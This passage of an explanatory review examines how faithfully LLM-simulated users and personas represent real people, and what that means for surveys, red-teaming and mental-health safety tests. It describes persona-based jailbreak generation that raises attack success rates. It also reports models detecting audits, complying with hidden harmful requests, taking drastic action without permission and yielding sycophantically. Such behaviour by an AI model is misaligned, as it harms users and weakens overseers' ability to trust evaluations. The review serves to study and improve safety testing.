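| Average answer across people | 60 | 50 |
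| Ana's general tendency to answer higher or lower | +5 | +5 |
| Ana's stable view on this particular question | +20 | −30 |
| Noise on the day | −3 | +4 |
| Ana's answer | 82 | 29 |

The two middle rows make up Ana's stable deviation from the average, the part that would remain if she answered again next month. A simulation that always gave the average would answer 60 and 50. Those answers would show which statement people agree with more, but nothing about Ana.

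Separating stable deviations from noise requires people who answered the same questions twice. In Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans, participants repeated some questions after about four weeks. Stable views accounted for 61.2% of the variation in people's deviations from the average, and noise accounted for the rest. No simulation can predict the noise, so 61.2% is the most any could explain. Of those 61.2 points, 54.8 were specific to particular questions, like Ana's distrust of apologies.

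Ahn and colleagues then examined published predictions from four projects. One is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), which is the largest test of digital twins. That study took people from the Twin-2K-500 sample, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including 279 about personality, and compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The other datasets are Twin-2K-500 itself, a collection of 210 social science experiments called SocSci210, and a 2016 American election survey. Accuracy is scored out of 100.

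| Dataset | Model | Spread compared with people | Deviations explained | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital-twin megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 4.4% | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 5.3% | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 0.49 | 1.8% | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Election survey | GPT-3 | 0.99 | 10.8% | 75.3 | 76.6 |

The models did learn something about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the megastudy's predictions to other participants, the share of deviations explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. Yet in all four datasets, the model's predictions were less accurate than simply predicting that each person would give the average of other people's answers.

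This happens because a wrong guess about how someone differs from the average does more harm than no guess. Suppose a model gets every average right. Let $s$ be the spread of its predictions divided by the spread of people's answers, and $r$ the correlation between predicted and real deviations. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, its mean squared error is

$$1+s^2-2rs$$

The model does better than the average only if this is below 1, which requires $s<2r$. Explaining 4.4% of deviations corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.21, so the spread of the megastudy twins' answers would have to be less than 0.42 times that of people's answers. It was 0.63 times, which makes the squared error about 13% larger than predicting the average for everyone. GPT-3 explained the largest share of deviations, but its predictions were spread almost as widely as people's answers, so it also did worse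 than the average.

The formula also shows why one simulation can't easily satisfy every standard. With an $r$ of 0.21, errors are smallest when $s$ is also 0.21, so the simulated people hardly differ from one another. A developer who chose prompts by their accuracy for individuals would therefore tend to choose ones that remove variety.

In the megastudy by Peng and colleagues, simulated answers were barely more accurate with a person's full record than with demographics alone. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring closeness to the real answers, the full record scored 0.748, demographics alone 0.746, no personal information 0.734 and random answers 0.629. Correlations across people, calculated separately for each question, differed more but were all weak: 0.20 with the full record, 0.15 with demographics and 0.08 with no personal information.

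Some of the individual variation that the models miss is predictable. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific variation, compared with about 10% for the model. The personas already contained some of the missing information. A simple regression that used the same personal records, and was trained on other participants' answers to each question, explained 9.0% of deviations in the megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500. This training gave the regression an advantage because it included how those records related to answers, but the results suggest that the models left much of the available information unused.

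### Newer models and fine-tuning

A newer model doesn't reliably help. Ahn and colleagues' megastudy found that GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of people's deviations, less than the older GPT-4.1. All of these models are now out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 clearly did better on the GSS than always guessing the most common answer, but no one has tested it on the megastudy's questions, so the improvement could come from the model, the interviews or the subject matter. Park and colleagues found that, with demographic prompts, Opus 5.5 compressed the spread of answers, whereas the much older GPT-4o hardly did.

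Fine-tuning on human answers can restore the spread but make predictions less accurate. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, and Ahn and colleagues found that the spread of its predictions in the megastudy rose from 63% to 93% of the human figure. But the question-specific variation that the model recovered fell from 4.3% to 1.7% of all variation in deviations, and the typical error in its averages rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini lost nearly all of its question-specific signal.

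Park and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on interviews and surveys, and its accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, higher than Opus 5.5 scored without fine-tuning. Its answers also came closer to human answers in how much they varied and in how attitudes related to each other. The difference is that they had trained their model on other participants' answers to the same questions it was tested on.

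In SocSci210, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of people's deviations in studies that were in its training data, but only 0.7% in studies that weren't. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% in those unseen studies. Training therefore helps most when a developer already has some people's answers to a question and wants to predict other people's answers to it. It probably helps less with simulated customers, who face a new situation in almost every conversation.

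Even training on the right questions can fail. In the economic games, Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model made smaller errors than any prompted simulation, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### More attributes, smaller differences

Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that adding attributes can make personas more alike. They built personas from age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background one at a time. For each persona, they averaged a model's final-layer activations over its answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured the distances between the personas' averages. The table shows the mean distance between personas in two versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

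| Attributes in the persona | After instruction tuning | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| + education | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| + decision-making style | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| + background | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Longer prompts alone don't explain why the distances shrink. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues kept the attributes fixed and varied the description from 12 tokens to about 2,000, the distances did not steadily shrink. They conclude that the attributes interfere with one another. The distances shrink more in instruction-tuned models, so the researchers also conclude that post-training makes the problem worse.

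The distances between personas may also shrink because extra information reduces stereotyping. With the richest personas, the two versions produce similar distances. They differ mainly when personas include only age and gender, which the instruction-tuned model separates much more widely. If a model exaggerates whatever little it knows about someone, extra detail could bring personas closer together while making them more realistic. Bhattacharyya and colleagues have no human distances to compare with, so their measurements can't distinguish this from a harmful loss of variety.

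Distance between activations is also only an indirect measure of behaviour. Two personas with similar activations might still make different choices, and a large distance might only reflect different wording of the same choice.

The same researchers also tested how well personas predicted real behaviour, and less detailed ones did better. They asked simulated people to judge marketing emails and companies' social media posts, then checked whether the average judgement correctly predicted high or low engagement. For emails, personas with only an age and gender were right 70% of the time, compared with 59% for detailed profiles of each company's ideal customers. For posts from fashion, airline and technology companies, the age-and-gender personas were right about 62% of the time, compared with 47% to 54% for the detailed profiles.

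This is evidence about average fidelity, since the task was to predict an audience's overall response. It also doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Ideal customers are a narrow group by design, whereas personas of different ages and genders are closer to a general audience, so the detailed profiles may have done worse because they described people less like the audience.

### Which details help?

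The opposing results on persona detail are compatible. A longer profile can bring age-group averages closer to human ones and make a persona answer more consistently without helping the model predict how a particular person would answer an unrelated question.

Detail helped most in predicting individuals' answers when it was relevant to the question. In Twin-2K-500, the question-specific signal the model recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variation in deviations on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, although people's views were about equally stable on both. Political attitudes tend to be correlated, so knowing some helps predict others. The GSS interviews also contained relevant detail. According to Park and colleagues, the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

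It also matters where the detail comes from. An interview contains facts about a real person that the model couldn't have guessed. When a model expands "Dana, 41, a school caretaker" into a biography, it can add only what it already associates with such a person, plus some arbitrary choices. Those choices may make simulated caretakers differ from one another, but nothing makes them differ in the ways real caretakers do. One paragraph about how a real customer handled an earlier dispute would probably help the parcel company more than ten invented pages about Dana's childhood and hobbies.

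### Interviews about personality

If relevant detail is what counts, an interview designed to reveal personality should work better than a general one. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research*, wrote 32 open-ended questions for this purpose, including one about an event that changed the course of the person's life. A chatbot interviewed 357 people with these questions, taking 34 minutes on average. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then read each transcript and completed the BFI-2 as the person interviewed.

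With GPT-4o, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.41 for agreeableness to 0.64 for extraversion. Each correlation compares people on a single trait, so a model can't raise it by giving everyone an average profile. The correlations were about as high as those Wang and colleagues quote from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, which used two-hour interviews. They were also well above the digital twins' 0.20, partly because each BFI-2 trait score averages 12 items, which cancels some of the noise.

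A short, well-targeted interview improves individual fidelity on personality questionnaires, but the evidence on distributional fidelity is mixed. When GPT-4o was given interviews, the standard deviations of single items differed from the human values by 0.34 points on average, which was better than with short biographies (0.44) but worse than with trait adjectives (0.16). However, interviews were the only one of the three methods that captured, to some extent, which items people disagree about most.

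Wang and colleagues also asked the simulated people how often they helped colleagues or behaved badly at work. Except for openness, personality traits were related to these behaviours in broadly the same directions as in the real participants, but the relationships were often too strong. So interviews with real people don't prevent a model from exaggerating the effects of traits.

### Programs that generate varied personas

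A developer with no real customers to interview can at least make sure that the invented ones differ. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for a good way to do this. It used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Each program first set every persona's position on the relevant scales, such as budget or dietary preferences for customers of a food delivery app, and then wrote the descriptions. Programs scored higher when the personas' questionnaire answers covered more of the possible range.

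Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 personas from the best program with 1,000 real people on the Big Five, which had not been used in the scoring. The personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution. Nemotron-Personas covered 51.5%, even though NVIDIA matches its demographics to census data, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with diversity in mind covered 54.1%. The extra variety was mostly realistic, since 98% of the personas fell within the range of the human answers.

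The improvement seemed to carry over to free text. In a scene where a distracted driver had badly damaged the persona's car, personas from the other methods stayed polite and cooperative, while some of the new ones lost their temper. Paglieri and colleagues based this comparison largely on reading examples, because measures of variety in free text can't easily separate differences in attitude from differences in style.

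Paglieri and colleagues improve distributional fidelity but don't try to match individuals. Their programs also spread personas as evenly as possible, so unusual people can appear more often than among real users. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a developer can resample the personas to match any target population, but she would need to know how common each combination of traits is among her customers. Resampling also can't add people who are missing from the original set.

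### Training on real users' messages

Developers can train a model on what users write instead of describing users better. Microsoft's UserLM, for example, learned to write the user's side of real conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* summarises similar work in education by Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), who used real tutoring conversations to evaluate simulated students' language, behaviour and knowledge. Prompted models did poorly, and models trained on human data did better but were still limited.

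Training on human text doesn't guarantee realism, though. Fine-tuned customer simulators had trouble following instructions, and training on literary characters made simulated populations narrower.

Training on real messages is best suited to improving style, such as the brevity and bluntness that prompted models lack. It doesn't teach a model how an anxious customer differs from a calm one unless the dataset records who was anxious, and ordinary chat logs contain no personality scores. A model trained on these logs could learn the full range of users' messages and still assign them to the wrong personas.

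### Reminders during a conversation

Personas tend to fade during a conversation, which reminders are meant to prevent. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested reminders in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who told a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages.

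Repeating the full persona prompt during the conversation slowed the later part of this decline by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22% to 27%. Giving reminders at fixed points worked as well overall as giving them only when the ratings had dropped. The most effective method used another model to compare the latest ratings with the first ones and write an instruction about which behaviours to show more or less. This slowed the decline by 87%, with ratings falling from 26.6 to 18.9.

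Some of that advantage came from the test's design, because the instructions targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated. The test also compared the simulated student with its own behaviour at the start of the conversation, not with real students. Reminders can therefore keep a persona consistent, but they will also preserve any exaggeration it started with.

Monitors that correct drift could also reduce effect fidelity. If Dana is furious in her first message and calmer after the assistant finds her parcel, a monitor that compares the two messages would treat the change as drift and prompt her to be angrier. To set the monitor correctly, the developer would have to know how quickly real customers calm down.

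## What do these failures do to red-team data and safety tests?

Safety tests often concern unusual users, such as people who are hostile, manipulative or in crisis. Simulated populations tend to vary less than real ones, and even a moderate loss of variety removes almost everyone at the extremes.

### How a narrower population loses its extremes

The following calculation is illustrative. Suppose agreeableness among the parcel company's customers follows a bell curve, and the developer worries most about customers at least two standard deviations below the average. The number of such customers in 100,000 is

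$$N=100{,}000\times\Phi\left(\frac{-2-m}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, $s$ is the simulated spread divided by the human spread, and $m$ is how far the simulated average lies above the human one, in human standard deviations. The last column of the table assumes that the assistant mishandles 20% of these very disagreeable customers and 0.1% of everyone else.

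| Population | $s$ | $m$ | Very disagreeable customers | Conversations mishandled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 1 | 0 | 2,275 | 553 |
| Simulation with less variety | 0.6 | 0 | 43 | 109 |
| Less variety and a higher average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 or 2 | 100 |

A test on the last population would miss more than four-fifths of the failures, even though the assistant treats each kind of customer the same as before. A spread of 0.6 is plausible because answers from digital twins built with GPT-4.1 had 0.63 times the spread of human answers. The shift of half a standard deviation is an assumption.

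Too little spread reduces the number of customers with rare combinations of traits more than the number with a single extreme trait. If disagreeableness and neuroticism were unrelated, about 52 in 100,000 human customers would score at least two standard deviations above the mean on both, as an extreme version of Dana might. If simulated customers had 0.6 times the human spread on each trait, about one in five million would score that high.

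This calculation applies to personas sampled without assigned trait levels, such as PersonaHub's one-line descriptions, where the temperament comes from the model. When a prompt assigns an extreme level, models tend to exaggerate it. The developer can therefore get very disagreeable customers by asking for them, but she decides how many there are, and they may behave worse than any real customer.

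### Personas that write attacks

Red-teamers usually ask LLMs to simulate particular kinds of people. *PersonaTeaming* starts from a public collection of harmful requests and has GPT-4o rewrite each one from a persona's point of view. Another model answers the rewritten request, and GPT-4o judges whether the answer is unsafe. The baseline method, RainbowPlus, varies only the type of risk and the style of attack.

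In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote two expert personas, a political strategist and a historical revisionist, and two ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor. In other conditions, a model invented a persona to suit each request. The 2025 version tested only GPT-4o, while the 2026 version averages results over six models, all now old.

| Persona added to the baseline | Attack success, GPT-4o (2025) | Attack success, six models (2026) | Prompt diversity, six models (2026) |
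|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas consistently raised the attack success rate. The best one raised it by 68% on average across the six models, much less than the "up to 144.1%" that Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly better than the baseline on GPT-4o and slightly worse across the six models, because they worked mainly on smaller models.

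The diversity score is higher when prompts share fewer words. The score depends heavily on the persona and the models. The yoga instructor persona lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.54 in the 2025 experiment but raised it in the 2026 one. Generated personas scored higher than fixed ones because prompts written for a single persona tend to repeat details about that person.

A high score does not show that the prompts resemble those of real attackers. A thousand prompts could try the same trick in different words, or use tricks that no person would think of. Neither study compared its prompts with human attacks, and *PersonaTeaming* acknowledges that its personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of people's expertise and experience.

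In the 2026 study, 11 professionals also used the method, and ten of them wrote personas of themselves. The attacks the model produced from their personas surprised all 11. One participant said some were "not necessarily things I would do or say" but still plausible and useful for breaking a model's safeguards. A persona can therefore help a red-teamer find new attacks even when it misrepresents the person it describes.

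The results can't show which kinds of people pose the most danger. They also provide little evidence about the harm an assistant might do to ordinary users, because every attack began as a harmful request, while many people who come to harm will have sincerely asked for help.

### Simulated users in distress

Tests of how chatbots treat vulnerable people need simulated users who hide their distress, refuse advice or hold false beliefs. VERA-MH, an open-source test, simulates users at risk of suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined whether clinicians recognised the traits that an early version of VERA-MH had assigned to its simulated users.

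Ten profiles each specified a level of suicide risk, from none to immediate, and how openly the user would talk about it. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 played these users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Clinicians then rated the users from the transcripts.

The clinicians' risk ratings matched the assigned level 71.6% of the time. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, they rated the risk lower than the profile specified. The models may have toned down severe distress, but some profiles describe people who reveal little, and a clinician reading the transcript might reasonably underestimate the risk to them. The overall match rate isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

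Ratings of openness matched the profile only 36.5% of the time, barely more than the one in three expected from guessing among three levels. This is a serious weakness because chatbots have the most trouble detecting risk when a user only hints at it. A developer who asked for a reticent user might get a fairly open one, which would make the test easier for the chatbot.

Clinicians found the simulated users' overall presentation mostly realistic (median 4 out of 5) but their way of communicating only somewhat realistic (median 3). They named repetition as the least realistic feature. Communication ratings also seemed to depend on which model played the user, with averages ranging from 2.52 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 3.21 for Gemini 3.

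VERA-MH scores chatbots more reliably than it simulates users. Its automated judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77). The judge scores the conversation itself, so it can correctly identify a bad reply even when the simulated user doesn't match its profile. But good scores with simulated users who were meant to be reticent are weak evidence that a chatbot can help people who really are reticent.

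*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more adversarial test, SIM-VAIL. It pairs each of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with each of six aims, such as seeking confirmation of a belief or permission for something risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the resulting 30 users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. It was told to stay in character while planning messages likely to make the chatbot fail.

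Twenty-seven doctors rated the simulated users' messages 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average. That seems much better than VERA-MH's result, but VERA-MH's clinicians read whole conversations. Each doctor here saw only one message and one reply at a time, and a rater who sees a single message can't notice that a user keeps repeating the same thing.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also showed that a chatbot's safety score can depend strongly on the simulated user's wording. In several hundred conversations, they found the chatbot's first clearly concerning reply and had a model rewrite the user message just before it to put less pressure on the chatbot, while keeping the same user and context. The chatbot's replies to the rewritten messages were much less concerning than its new replies to the original messages. So a simulator that exaggerates or softens a persona can change the score without any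 change in the chatbot.

SIM-VAIL describes its simulated user profiles as a way to stress-test chatbots and doesn't claim that they represent real patients. It calls the results a "risk floor", which is reasonable if it means that at least these kinds of failure exist. The term would be misleading as a minimum frequency, because real users don't usually plan their messages to make a chatbot fail.

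### Matching proportions and comparing reactions

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, make a stronger claim for their simulated patients. They wanted credible stand-ins for people with alcohol use disorder, in realistic proportions. They took five types of patient from a national survey and created three versions of each, with different levels of readiness to change. They ran more simulations of the more common types. Young adults, for example, make up 31.5% of people with the disorder and had nine of the 30 simulated courses of therapy with each AI therapist.

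Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the patient. Before writing each message, it interprets what the therapist said and updates ten scores for states such as hopelessness and craving. Between sessions, a model also generates the events of the patient's week, including any relapse, suicide attempt or decision to leave therapy.

To validate the simulated patients, Steenstra and colleagues had them complete clinical questionnaires and compared the results with the assigned traits. The correlation for hopelessness was 0.97, and the patients' names and ages matched perfectly. But each prompt contained the full persona and its assigned scores, so the questionnaires mostly tested whether the model could translate its instructions into answers.

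Stronger evidence came from nine professionals and graduate students who read 30 first sessions. They rated the simulated patients 3.77 out of 5 overall for realism, and 3.47 on whether they could be mistaken for real ones. One reader compared a patient's language to "a dramatic Disney movie" but thought people might write that way in text-based therapy. Another noticed that a patient supposedly ready for change sounded hopeless.

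Even if a simulation runs each type of patient in the right proportion, its outcomes are useful only if a bad session harms simulated patients about as much as it harms real ones (effect fidelity). Every simulated patient left therapy after one session with a deliberately cruel AI therapist. This shows the simulation can detect extreme mistreatment, but without outcomes from real patients, we can't tell whether it gets the effects of ordinary mistakes right.

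*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing different reactions from the same simulated teenager. When a chatbot refuses a request, for example, the program copies the conversation. The teenager accepts the refusal in one copy and presses the chatbot to comply in another. The copies share the same history, so the earlier conversation can't explain why the chatbot fails more often in one of them.

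The study covered 18 chatbots and 32,555 conversations. When the teenager pushed back, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on substance misuse, 11.8 on mental health diagnosis and 9.7 on medication advice. When the teenager declined help from other people, failures to discourage emotional dependence on the chatbot rose by 17.6 points. A system prompt giving the user's age range and instructions for protecting teenagers reduced that last increase to 1.6 points, but pushback still raised diagnosis failures by 9.9 points.

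A simulator that always accepted refusals and offers of help would miss these failures. But the experiment can't show how often the failures happen in practice, because that depends on how often real teenagers push back. Pushback would add about 1.2 points to the failure rate for diagnosis if teenagers pushed back after 10% of refusals, and 4.7 points if they did so after 40%.

Mock and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Terra to play the teenagers after clinicians compared it with another model. The table shows how researchers checked the simulated users in each test.

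| Test | Who judged realism | What they saw | Result | Purpose of the simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Clinicians | Whole conversations | Medians of 4 for presentation and 3 for communication, out of 5 | Cover different levels of risk and openness |
| SIM-VAIL | 27 doctors | One message and reply at a time | 4.15 out of 5 | Stress-test chatbots |
| Alcohol therapy simulation | Nine professionals and students | First sessions, with the persona and its internal states | 3.77 out of 5 | Stand in for real patients, in realistic proportions |
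| SAFE-Teen | Four clinicians | Five conversations with the chosen model | Seven ratings of "very realistic" and five of "mostly realistic" | Compare reactions within one scenario |

These ratings come from professionals, and no adolescents checked SAFE-Teen's messages. Clinicians can judge only whether a particular patient might write a given message. Every message in a set could pass that check even if far too many of the simulated patients were eloquent and talkative.

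### Results that change with the simulator

Even in routine customer service, a test result can depend on which model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent in τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who saw only the 67.0% and 75.9% results might think the agent had improved by nearly nine points. The agent may have scored higher with Sonnet 4.5 because that model followed the customer's instructions better, or because the benchmark was in its training data.

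The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers in 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on whether the agent succeeded in zero, one, two, three, four or all five attempts with a GPT-4o customer. To compare real and simulated customers, they used a calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_i w_i\left|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{simulated}}\right|$$

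Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of 15 means the simulated success rate is off by 15 percentage points at a typical level.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
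| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed statistically significantly between American dialects but not between countries. The dialect gap was largest among participants aged 55 and over, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

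An overall average can hide these errors. The simulated success rates run from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so they average 50%. Speakers of Standard American English, across all ages, had almost the same average, 50.6%. But the simulation's calibration error for this group was still 11.7 points, because it underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others.

Some of this error comes from how Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks. An agent whose true success rate on a task is 30% will still fail five times in a row about 17% of the time. The task would then be placed at the 0% level, and people would appear to do surprisingly well on it. This problem affects every group's calibration error, so it does little to explain the differences between groups.

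The researchers removed identity cues from the prompts and used the same prompts for every simulated customer. The study therefore shows that one default customer represents some groups less well than others. It didn't test whether personas describing those groups would represent them better, and such personas could caricature them.

Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. In a sample of 45 failed conversations of each kind, the agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated ones and 24.5% of the real ones. The customer was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated ones and 62.2% of the real ones. Human customers misunderstood tasks or completed only part of them, so a developer who relied on simulated customers would see too little of the confusion her assistant must handle.

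SIM-VAIL provides a smaller example of the same problem in safety testing. When GPT-5 replaced Claude models as both the simulated user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a 1-to-10 scale. That was still lower than any other chatbot's original score, but the researchers didn't repeat the test with the other chatbots. They also changed the simulated user and the judge together, so we can't tell which caused the increase.

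### Sycophancy tests need users who are wrong

Some tests of sycophancy depend on a user who rejects a correct answer. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditing, counts a case as sycophantic if the assistant switches from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. If the assistant's first answer was wrong, changing it may be the right response.

A simulator that objects mainly when the assistant is wrong makes such a test harder to interpret. If an assistant challenged 1,000 users and was right 800 times, then at the rates Huang measured, GPT-6 Luna would dispute the 200 mistaken challenges about twice as often as real users would.

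| | Pushback when the assistant is right | Pushback when the assistant is wrong | Share of pushback that tests for sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 154 | 48 | 76% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 169 | 98 | 63% |

A test that treated every change of answer as sycophancy would penalise the assistant for accepting many valid corrections. If a test scored only the accuracy of final answers, an assistant that always gave way would benefit from the simulator's knowledge and might look more accurate than it would with real users.

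The problem is worse when the test begins with a user who states a false belief. When the assistant endorsed such a belief, Huang's real users seldom objected, so most conversations could continue with the error intact. GPT-6 Luna, simulating the user, objected more than half the time. In a longer test, it would often correct the false belief before the developer could see whether the assistant kept reinforcing it.

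The stance gap doesn't measure this problem directly, because it compares reactions to agreement and disagreement regardless of who is right. Developers can avoid part of the problem by assigning the user's position and reaction, as SAFE-Teen does, and by recording whether the assistant was right before the user objected. They should also check that the simulator defended the false belief, since an instruction to use only the user's knowledge reduced GPT-6 Luna's corrections but didn't eliminate them.

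### Can an unnatural user reveal the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can tell real use from audits by Petri, the auditing tool in which one model invents a situation and plays the user. The model under test saw two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and was asked which was more realistic. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the audit 14% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%, Claude Opus 4.8 2% and GPT-5.5 1%.

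The researchers then made the auditor revise each action before continuing. It wrote four versions, and a copy of the model under test criticised each one twice, suggested improvements and chose the version that looked most like real use. Audits now won 26% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 6% with GPT-5.5. The models also said less often that they might be in a test, although GPT-5.5 had rarely said so before.

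Making the audits more realistic made them longer, less blunt and more gradual, which changed the results. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, whereas it had refused openly harmful requests in the original audits. Both Claude models also gave in when a sympathetic user pushed back once. GPT-5.5 behaved better overall, mainly because the new audits left out the dramatic situations in which it had taken drastic action without permission.

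This evidence is relevant to simulated users but doesn't isolate their effect, because Petri's auditor also writes the assistant's instructions and invents the results of its software tools, either of which could reveal a test. To measure the user's contribution, researchers would have to change only the user's messages. The revised audits also changed the situations the models faced, so the models may have behaved differently for reasons unrelated to whether they suspected a test.

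Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised SIM-VAIL as an audit. The chatbots they tested were older, and the conversations included no elaborate software environment. But a model can detect signs of a test without mentioning them, so the lack of such comments doesn't prove that the simulated user seemed real.

### When a stress test is enough

The defence of SIM-VAIL applies to many safety tests. A representative sample of 1,000 parcel customers would include only about 23 very disagreeable ones, so a developer looking for failures would spend most of her budget on conversations unlikely to reveal any. Simulating 500 difficult customers is more efficient, and any dangerous advice they receive is a real fault.

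This defence also works for some comparisons. The developer can have the same model play the same difficult customers for two versions of an assistant and see which version handles them better. The result may not carry over to real people, however. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* points out that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator.

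A stress test doesn't need a representative population, but its rare users must still behave in the ways that make them dangerous. This matters more when an assistant passes, because a clean result is reassuring only if the test included the dangerous cases. A list of persona prompts doesn't guarantee that. VERA-MH asked for particular levels of openness and often got others. Models asked to play manipulators may just become rude, and directive amplification can turn a worried customer into a theatrical one.

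There can also be a trade-off between realism and coverage. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared carefully revised audits with longer, branching audits that used a similar amount of computing. The worst branches revealed more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but were less realistic. The revised audits also strayed further from their assigned scenarios. A developer could use blunt, varied audits to search for failures, then use more natural ones to check whether those failures persist when the test is harder to recognise.

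To estimate how often failures will happen, she also needs to know how common each kind of user is. In the parcel example, a stress test might correctly find failure rates of 20% among very disagreeable customers and 0.1% among the rest. Weighting these by the real proportions, 2.275% and 97.725%, gives an overall rate of about 0.55%. If the simulator exaggerates disagreeable customers so much that the assistant fails with 40% of them, the estimate rises to 1.0%, even though the proportions are right.

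## What happens when models are trained on simulated users, and what should be checked first?

Training an assistant with unrealistic simulated users can change how it treats everyone who uses it later, whereas testing with them can mislead the developer but doesn't change the assistant. How training changes the assistant depends on what the developer does with the simulated conversations.

If a developer fine-tunes an assistant on saved transcripts of conversations with Dana, a simulated customer, the assistant learns to imitate the replies to Dana, and Dana's messages determine which situations those replies cover. If Dana always volunteers her order number, the transcripts contain no examples of asking for one. If the developer trains on Dana's ratings, the assistant learns to write whatever Dana scores highly, including things no real customer would like. The assistant can also practise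 in live conversations with Dana through reinforcement learning, which strengthens the replies that lead to higher scores, but it may then learn habits that work only on her.

### Practising against a simulated user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and changed only the simulated user each copy was trained with. Two other models, not the simulated user, scored the conversations.

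The simplest simulated user was a larger Qwen model told to act as a person with a particular aim. Another version started from a real user's opening message, and another had a short persona such as "Be Impatient". For the most realistic version, the researchers fine-tuned the model on users' messages from WildChat. They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the last reply in each conversation, and other models check it against a list of requirements. The researchers also had 283 people write blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

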